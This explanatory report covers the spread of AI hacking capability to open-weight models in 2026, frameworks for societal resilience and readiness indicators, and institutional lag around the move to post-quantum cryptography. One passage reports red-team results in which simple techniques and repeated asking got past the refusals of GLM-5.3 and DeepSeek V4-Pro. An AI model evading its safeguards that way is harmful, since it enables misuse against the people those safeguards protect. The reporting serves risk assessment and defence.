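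Hacking skill does not always spread more slowly than general ability, although Epoch AI's figures point that way. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on hacking, so it was less far behind on hacking than overall.

The lag between closed and open models can shorten without open models getting closer in ability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and that by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. An eight-month lag at the older rate meant that closed models were twice as capable as open ones, and a lag of five and a half months at the newer rate means they are slightly more than twice as capable. Defenders have less time than before, although attackers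 with open models are about as far behind the frontier in ability as they were.

### When Mythos-level hacking skill spread

Part of the skill that alarmed people in April 2026 was never scarce. Epoch AI distinguishes between discovering a software flaw and developing an exploit for it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had showcased. Analysing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but the studies suggest that the ability to discover flaws was less exclusive to defenders than the announcement implied. Claude Mythos Preview stood out because it could also build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

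An early estimate was that this hacking ability would stay scarce for six to 24 months, but among closed models the scarcity lasted only weeks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI found that it and Mythos Preview showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far. By late June an improved version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That week, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that restricting access had become pointless, and cited a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an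 intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

That was about two months premature. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks to do safety work. Z.ai published them in late August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

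Whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) describes the same results more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that would be January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos Preview.

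The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it is the first open-weight model to equal Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months, within the range AISI had measured in July.

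Open-weight models therefore reached Mythos-level skill at most about seven months after the announcement, and possibly in under five. The early estimate was right only at its lowest end, and a defender who planned for its midpoint of 15 months had less than half the expected time.

The buffer was somewhat longer for anyone who took earlier signs seriously. Opus 4.6, released in February, had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Counting from that release, the buffer was between just under seven and about nine months. That is long enough for a two-month repair, even after a slow start, but not for the years of work that Anthropic thought necessary to secure the world's software.

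### What could have made the buffer longer

The developers of open models tried to lengthen the buffer. Z.ai's two-week delay gave selected security partners a head start, but it was short compared with a lag of five months. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but they quote critics who say such safeguards are harder to enforce after people download a model. Anthropic's tests support this. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. AISI, which has no such interest, found similar weaknesses in earlier open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, asking a few more times was enough to make it comply.

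Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own figures for exploiting real software flaws. The published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the original Kimi K3. Moonshot said it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. It met that goal on this test, since by its own figures a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. But the weakened model was still the first open model to equal Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so removing the data did little to delay the spread of this capability.

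Z.ai also disputes that a longer buffer is always better. It argues that advanced tools for defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the few organisations that a closed developer selects.

Both sides of the nonproliferation dispute can find support in these events. As Toner predicted, an ability that one company guarded closely in spring was available to download by autumn. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments had hardly tried to prevent this. US officials accuse Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, better enforcement might have slowed Moonshot down and lengthened the buffer, which Toner also wants. But it seems unlikely that enforcement could have kept the ability scarce permanently, because Z.ai and DeepSeek were so close behind.

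No visible disaster immediately followed the end of scarcity. About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he admitted to being nervous and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He notes that an attacker with an exploit for a web browser still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Each of these steps gives defenders another chance to stop the attack after the buffer has run out.

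## Where a society can reduce harm, and how its readiness is assessed

Defenders can still prevent much of the harm from an AI capability after it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to its harmful effects into five steps, to help people find places to intervene. Many of those places are well outside AI companies.

### From a new capability to its harmful effects

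The path begins with development, when someone builds an AI system that has the capability. Diffusion makes the system available to users. Someone then uses it, on purpose or by accident, in a way that could do harm. If that use leads to a harmful event, such as a break-in, the event is the initial harm, and the losses that follow are the impact.

Governments and companies can influence development and diffusion by changing what a model can do or who has access to it. Measures at the three later steps count as adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

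The paper's running example is a scam email tailored to its recipient. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the framework, applies the same example to financial fraud. Suppose criminals use an AI model to write to everyone at an engineering firm. Each email seems to come from a colleague and mentions a real project. An accounts clerk follows a link and types her password into a fake login page. The criminals use the password to change a supplier's bank details, and the firm's next payment to that supplier goes to the criminals instead.

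| Step | What happens | Possible measure | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model to refuse requests for fraudulent ones | The AI developer |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Close the accounts of customers who break the rules | The company that runs the service |
| Use | Criminals write and send the emails | Avoidance: hide staff contact details, prosecute fraud | The firm, police and prosecutors |
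| Initial harm | The clerk gives away her password | Defence: filter emails, train staff, ask for a second proof of identity at login | The firm and its email provider |
| Impact | The firm pays the criminals | Remedy: insure or compensate victims | Insurers and government |

Prosecution comes after the crime but counts as avoidance, because its main value is in deterring other criminals. The boundary between defence and remedy depends on which event we choose as the initial harm. A rule that a second employee must confirm any change of bank details is a remedy if the initial harm is the stolen password, and a defence if it is the stolen payment. Bernardi and colleagues accept that people can divide the same events in several equally valid ways. The choice of label matters much less than whether the firm has assigned someone to check these changes.

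Measures at different steps multiply one another's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals send 100,000 scam emails a month to the firms in one industry. Filters stop 95% of them, 2% of those that arrive fool someone, and a second check stops 80% of the resulting payments. If the average theft is £10,000, the monthly loss is

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20 × £10,000 = £200,000

If AI lets criminals send ten times as many emails and makes each one twice as likely to fool its reader, the loss rises to £4 million. Better filters that stop 99% of these emails, and a second check that catches 95% of fraudulent payments, would bring it back to £200,000, even though neither measure is perfect and the AI model is as capable as before. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because an email good enough to pass a filter is also more likely than average to fool a person.

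Bernardi and colleagues want more effort at these later steps partly because any fixed capability gets cheaper to obtain over time. They also point out that restrictions on models can block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers. A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be of little use to a charity raising money, while a second check on payments does the charity no harm.

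### The cycle of adaptation

No list of measures stays adequate for long. If filters catch most scam emails, criminals may switch to telephone calls with cloned voices. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps that a society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

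For email fraud, the cycle could start with tests of how persuasively a new model writes, followed by banks' reports of thefts. Researchers could then compare responses, for example by training half of a firm's staff to recognise scams and then sending all staff fake ones. If the training worked, other firms could adopt it, and later theft reports would show whether it kept working.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to run this cycle well. A society can be resilient in this sense before it has adapted to a particular threat. It can also be well protected against one threat by luck and have little ability to handle the next.

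The cycle can fail even when experts know what to do. Their advice may not reach the people who have to act, or no organisation may have the staff and authority to carry it out. Some measures also need several countries to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers became widely understood. AI's role in a harm is also often hard to see. For example, a firm that loses money to a scam email may never learn whether AI wrote it.

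Many of those who could help build resilience also have little reason to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, explains that the benefits are spread so widely that each company or agency tends to invest too little. For instance, a firm that publishes the details of a scam it fell for helps its competitors and embarrasses itself.

### Turning readiness into indicators

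A government needs measurable indicators to assess how ready its country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from research on natural disasters. It first defines the qualities that are expected to affect how badly a country suffers, then chooses indicators to stand in for each one.

Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity is the ability to plan and adjust over the following years, so that later shocks are rarer or milder. Transformative capacity is the ability to make lasting changes to the system itself. Gandhi and colleagues treat it as part of adaptive capacity for now.

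In the email example, a bank that can freeze a suspicious payment the same afternoon has coping capacity. A country that trains more security specialists and tightens its standards shows adaptive capacity. Redesigning payments so that a stolen password is no longer enough to move money would take transformative capacity. Coping can conflict with transformation because it preserves the system that transformation would replace. For example, a bank that becomes good at refunding victims may feel less pressure to fix the weakness that criminals exploit.

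Gandhi and colleagues tried their method on Australia, using published data about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. A selection from the cyber indicators shows how much they could measure.

| Quality | Indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | People who use the internet | 97.1% |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) |
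| Coping | Software developers on the website GitHub, standing in for security professionals | 1.8 million |
| Coping | How widely organisations install security updates | No figure |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required security practices in 2024 | 15% |
| Adaptive | Public understanding of AI | No figure |
| Transformative | Use of AI to find and fix flaws in important systems | Projects and plans, no figure |

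Some of these numbers are poor proxies. For example, most programmers on GitHub do not work in network defence. The lack of a figure for how quickly organisations install security updates is a bigger problem, because a country's safety depended heavily on that speed after Claude Mythos Preview.

Sources can also give very different impressions of the same country. The International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index puts Australia in its top tier, as a "role model" for others, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required practices. An index that awards points for strategies and agencies can easily fail to show whether anyone follows the rules.

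Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They had no agreed standard of adequate readiness and no comparable results for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was ready. They did identify specific weaknesses, such as a shortage of security staff and the lack of a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. That list is probably more useful than a total score to a minister deciding where to spend money.

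*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify statements about AI in 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Cybersecurity was one of the most common concerns, and companies often mentioned AI-written scam emails. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk in a way the researchers counted as substantive. To count, a report had to explain how the harm could happen and give concrete controls or targets, rather than just make a general statement such as that AI "may impact our business".

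This is better evidence of awareness than of readiness. Companies may have good controls that they prefer not to describe, since details could help attackers or create legal liability. The reports are also a poor record of harm. Jaworski and Sutton found only four that described an incident caused by AI, which they attribute mainly to companies reporting incidents elsewhere. Even so, the reports mention risks far more often than they explain what to do about them. In *Load-Bearing*, published in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) similarly warn that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

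A company can protect itself well and still leave others more exposed. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, therefore adapted the Australian exercise to measure how a company's AI agents affect the resilience of others. They drew up 16 indicators and looked for evidence of them in 21 public Microsoft documents. They found the most evidence for measures that also help Microsoft sell products, such as security tools and ways of verifying an agent's identity. They found less evidence for emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by Microsoft's agents, and public reports of failures. Public documents cannot show what Microsoft does privately, but this pattern is what one would expect from commercial incentives.

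### Whether readiness predicts anything

If people call a society resilient whenever it comes through a crisis well, the word doesn't explain why it did. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use "resilience" to mean a capacity, a process or a successful outcome. Their answer is to measure the capacity before any shock happens. Bernardi and colleagues' definition also allows this, because an observer can check in advance whether a country collects fraud reports, tests responses and acts on the results.

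Measuring early avoids the circularity, but it does not show that the indicators are the right ones. That requires checking whether countries or companies with good scores later suffer less harm. Until this is known, a good score gives some reason to hope for less harm but cannot reliably predict it. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing their indicators with databases of AI incidents, but nobody has done this yet. In February, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities published in July, made societal resilience one of its main areas.

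Indicators can also miss new threats. Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control over AI because they thought nobody had defined it well enough to assess a society's readiness for it. Much of their health data came from an index published in 2021. They recommend updating the indicators as evidence improves and treating the results as a preliminary contribution to planning. That is reasonable, but an update can cover a new threat only after somebody has recognised it. Simons and colleagues defend resilience because it helps people absorb surprises that nobody specified in advance. General resources such as spare staff, reserve funds and fast communication help with this, but a checklist of known threats may not show whether a society has them.

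Separate indicators can also hide how one service depends on another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline employees from getting to work. An assessment of the airports alone would have been too optimistic.

Talk of resilience may also shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who have to live with it. Simons and colleagues raise this objection themselves and warn that the term could become an "empty buzzword". In the email example, a developer could tell the engineering firm to train its clerks better. Bernardi and colleagues reject this use of their argument. They describe restrictions on capabilities as crucially important and say that successful adaptation should not leave developers free to make risky decisions.

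### When one failure is too many

Roads became safer as people learned from many crashes. Email fraud allows the same kind of learning, because each theft does limited damage and firms can study it before the next one.

Stopping 99% of scam emails would be excellent, but the same rate can be too low against attacks from which a society could not recover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that terrorists attempt such an attack ten times a year. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Stopping 99.9% would reduce this to about 10%, which most people would still find unacceptable.

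Bernardi and colleagues recognise that a harm may become permanent before a society has time to respond. They answer that adaptation should complement restrictions, and that neither guarantees safety. They thereby concede much of the argument for nonproliferation in the worst cases.

Adaptation can reduce the harm from catastrophes. An outbreak of an engineered disease cannot be undone, but its size depends on how soon doctors detect it and whether they have stocks of medicine. Governments have to build these defences using forecasts and test them in exercises, because it would be too late to learn from the real event.

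Harm from loss of control is harder to reduce. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual form of it, in which institutions hand over more and more important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulation could reserve some decisions for people, and audits could catch bad decisions. As a remedy, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies. That could work while people are still able to remove the systems, which they would not be after a complete loss of control.

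## How long institutions take to change

To reduce the harm from an AI capability, some institution usually has to change what it does. For example, a bank might add a second check on payments, or a health ministry might start to stock medicines. Such changes are easier to speed up if we know which part takes the most time.

### The stages of institutional lag

An institution has to recognise that something has changed, decide what to do and put the decision into practice. The new practice then has to spread to everyone else who needs it, and people have to find and correct the mistakes in it. Money and urgency can shorten every stage, but each has a minimum length that is hard to reduce.

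Recognising a gain in AI capability takes an institution at least as long as checking the evidence for it. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic sent new mathematical results about encryption to several outside cryptographers. Their Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. The review was fast because Anthropic went straight to people who already knew the subject. An institution that relies on an annual survey can take a year just to notice a change.

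Decisions often have to wait for a scheduled date. A department that discovers a need just after settling its annual budget may have no money for it until the next budget, and a proposal that needs a new government may have to wait years for an election. Officials can act sooner in an emergency, as US bank regulators did when they paused some cyber examinations after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

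How quickly an institution can implement a change depends on its people and equipment. Suppose a university rewrites a three-year computing degree this winter and starts teaching it in autumn 2027. The first students will graduate in 2030, when most of the profession will still have the old training. Equipment can take even longer. If an organisation's machines last 15 years and it replaces a fifteenth of them each year, it will have replaced only 27% after four years, and it can go faster only by scrapping machines that still work.

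How fast a practice spreads depends on the slowest organisations that need it. A large company can assign a team to adopt it, while its smallest supplier may have nobody to do the work. If the two exchange data, the company has to keep the old method running until the supplier has switched.

An institution has to use a new practice for at least one full round before correcting it. A school that changes its examinations in September learns the following summer whether the change worked, so three attempts take three years. Planners can save time by overlapping the stages of a change, for example by training staff before a rule is final, but they have to redo some of the work if the rule changes.

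### Lag measured in AI progress

The same delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If time horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a process that lasts L months. The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, except in the last column, which uses the pre-2024 rate of about threefold growth a year for comparison.

| Length of process | Doublings at the latest rate | Growth in time horizon | Growth at the pre-2024 rate |
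|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100-fold | 9-fold |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000-fold | 81-fold |

At the current growth rate, the best horizon would rise from about 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, during a two-year regulatory process started today. At the older rate, it would reach about 240 hours, or six weeks of work. A process that has not slowed down can therefore fall further behind than it used to. It would now have to take about eleven months to span as few doublings as a two-year process did before 2024.

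These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because the doubling time has already changed a great deal and could change again in either direction. If it held for four years, the horizon would reach 270,000 hours, more than a century of one person's work, and nobody could check that by timing people on such tasks. A hundredfold longer horizon also doesn't make a model a hundred times as useful or dangerous, since a computer can mark most of METR's tasks, but much real work is harder to judge.

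In the 20 months after March 2025, the best measured horizon for AI agents grew from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Rules drafted over that period but based on what agents could do at the start would have been designed for much weaker agents than existed by the end.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Organisations around the world are now replacing public-key cryptography, which protects bank logins, private messages and much else on the internet. RSA, one of the most widely used forms, uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number into its two primes can read the messages encrypted with it.

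In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly break widely used forms of public-key encryption. No such computer exists yet. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements, and it published the first finished standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024. Much of that time was useful because rival teams spent it attacking the proposals. SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, might have become a standard if the competition had been quicker, but in 2022 researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

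Most organisations have yet to move to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the US government's and Google's deadlines. NIST's earlier timetable comes from the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

| Who | Date | What should happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases use post-quantum methods |
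| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | They finish moving their own systems |
| Google | 2029 | It finishes moving its own systems |
| US federal government | 2030 (originally 2035) | Agencies complete the change |
| NIST's earlier timetable | 2030 and 2035 | NIST first discourages the old methods, then forbids them |

Officials originally planned the change because of quantum computers, but in 2026 AI gave them another reason to hurry. Since February 2020, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had been 829 bits long. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, used the company's Devin agent to factor one of 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor one of 896 bits, raising the record by another 34 bits (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

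This sounds more alarming than it is. For the best publicly known method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, each of the two new records took about 2.6 times as much work as the record before it. Breaking a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, and breaking a 2048-bit key, a common size today, about 35 billion times as much. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the 896-bit effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or 30 years of work for one graphics processor. At that rate, a 1024-bit key would need about 900 GPU-years, which a thousand processors could supply in eleven months, and a 2048-bit key would need about a trillion GPU-years.

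The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, which skilled people could have done earlier. They found no new mathematical attack. The September records therefore gave little reason to bring forward the deadline for 2048-bit keys. They mattered more for old 1024-bit keys, which became even easier to attack in November. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to cut the cost of an attack. NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, but some old systems still use them.

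In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses privately to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and secure communications, and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Eight technology companies backed the faster upgrade the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

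Secrecy gives attackers less information, but it also makes the problem harder for defenders to recognise. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that officials have not named the affected encryption methods, so the public has to work out what is happening from hints. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method on the web, were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

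Changing a deadline is much faster than changing the equipment. An executive order in June cut five years from the federal timetable, and on 3 December NIST said it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable of its own. Organisations still have to replace their equipment, and the NSA has told them to start by listing where they use the old encryption methods and which devices they cannot update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so a careless purchase now could extend the delay by years. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money and plenty of engineers, expect to finish by mid-2027, but a hospital with 15-year-old scanners cannot work to that schedule.

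Rushing is also risky. Soghoian warns that a hurried change could take important systems offline, and compares the situation to fixing computer systems before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach" for most users and faster change for those with sensitive data or critical systems.

Some data, unlike a public web page, must stay secret for much longer than an organisation needs to switch encryption methods. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years and an organisation needs y years to switch, the organisation is in trouble when x + y is greater than z, the number of years until someone can break the old method. Suppose a hospital finishes switching at the end of 2030 and its records must stay private for ten years.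 Any break before the end of 2040 could expose some of them, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such messages.

The replacement may also need correcting. The results Anthropic sent to cryptographers in November concern the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. CIRG found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. But it expects the attack to improve, and cannot yet say whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break in practice. It recommends continuing with the change, because the old methods are weaker against quantum computers. It also recommends building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one method for another, which is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions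 that are easy to correct. Such systems cost more at first, but they could save an organisation from repeating every stage at the same slow pace.

### Decades of diffusion, or a century in a decade

Both sides in the main dispute over the pace of change accept that institutions are slow, but they disagree about whether this will hold back the effects of AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. A large language model is an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. An article in Jotwell, a legal journal, illustrates the argument with law firms. A developer may build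 a better model and a software company may turn it into a legal research tool, but law firms still have to start using the tool on a large scale.

Each stage can move only so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that major economic and social effects will take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt as adoption grows. They call this their median expectation and do not attach probabilities to it. They favour resilience and policies that reduce uncertainty, and argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could make matters much worse.

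The thesis attracted new interest in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome this as support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds about AI's whole trajectory. By the same standard, Claude Mythos Preview alone cannot refute the thesis. Because the thesis is about adoption, a stronger model is only indirect evidence against it.

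The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what this would be like, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this version, people first walk on the moon in 1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

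MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would speed up technological change more than human decisions, because people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They compare the uneven speed-up to living through the last century's technological change at the normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advice might help people make better decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people can leave every problem to future AI.

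Their case rests on the growth of research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of work AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold. This is because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available grows about 2.5-fold. If AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort now, a year later people would contribute 1.04 units and AI 25, a 13-fold increase in the total.

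Progress would grow less than effort, since researchers also need experiments. If effort and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, 13 times the effort with the same number of experiments would raise output only about 3.6-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics to speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

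Past technologies mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Ogburn found a lag about as long in American forestry policy. AI already looks different in how quickly people started using it. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. They could start quickly because the service ran on phones and computers they already owned, whereas electricity needed wires and motors. But trying a chatbot is only a small part of adoption. The rest consists of changes in work, which easy access does little to speed up.

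AI companies are an important exception to slow adoption. The same organisation invents the model, builds the tools and uses them, sometimes before customers know that the model exists. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, which shows how quickly adoption can happen there. But this is far from a compressed century. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated how much AI progress feeds back into AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or computing power. They put the actual figure at about 9% but found that it had been rising.

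The data behind the calculation are poor, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they point out that AI could become good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other valuable work. Even if AI could replace researchers at the same cost, slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs.

When a discovery by a few researchers creates the need to change, the speed at which everyone else adopts AI is a poor guide to how much time institutions have. In cryptography, researchers at two companies found the weaknesses with models that nobody outside those companies could use, and banks needed to replace their encryption sooner whether or not they had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that slow adoption gives institutions time, could fairly reply that officials see no immediate threat and that organisations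 had already begun the change for another reason. Their account also fits the replacement itself, which will take years even with urgent deadlines.

The evidence so far supports each forecast in some fields. Hospitals, courts and most offices will probably still change slowly. AI is already speeding up research in mathematics and computing, as MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, but there is much less evidence of a similar change in fields that depend on slow experiments. Institutions that rely on mathematical or software security have the least reason to plan for decades of gradual change.

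### Whether institutions have become weaker

Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that institutions have become worse at absorbing shocks from new technology, whereas we have so far assumed that they are about as capable as they used to be. In their model, people find destructive uses first because destroying things is easier than building them. Laws, treaties and customs then bring the harm under control. For example, nuclear weapons came about a decade before civilian nuclear electricity, but no country has used them in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi think this process now fails more often, partly because new technologies arrive faster and partly because institutions have been "weakening and ossifying".

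Faster technological change could explain the failures even if institutions work as well as they used to. Suppose an institution needs 20 years to absorb a major shock. If shocks arrive every 25 years, it can absorb each one before the next, but if they arrive every ten years, it will soon be dealing with two at once. The growing number of unsolved problems that Gabe and Shimi describe is therefore not enough to show that institutions have declined.

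There is some support for the idea that institutions have become too rigid to change. In 2011, Marchant described gridlocked legislatures and ossified regulation. Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, trained a language model to find signs of uncertainty about institutions in the archive of *The Times* of London. Their index suggests that this uncertainty is as high now in the United States and the United Kingdom as in the early 1940s. This is a sign of strain, but it does not measure how well institutions absorb shocks. Callen and colleagues look for moments when institutions could develop in several different ways, which fits poorly with that idea of rigidity. The uncertainty of the early 1940s was also followed by the founding of the United Nations and the World Bank.

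Institutions were not obviously quicker to change in the past. The lag in forestry policy that Ogburn described ended in 1904, long before the decline that Gabe and Shimi describe. Countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Avoiding nuclear war also took some luck. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

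Recent events do not settle the question. In 2026 officials cut five years from a federal deadline, and eight technology companies, several of them fierce rivals, backed a government warning on the day it appeared. These decisions were quick, but it is not yet clear whether organisations will carry them out. A fair test would compare how long institutions took to adapt to similar shocks in different decades, using the same rule each time for when the delay began. Without that comparison, the better-supported half of Gabe and Shimi's explanation is that new technology arrives faster.

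## Software security after Claude Mythos Preview

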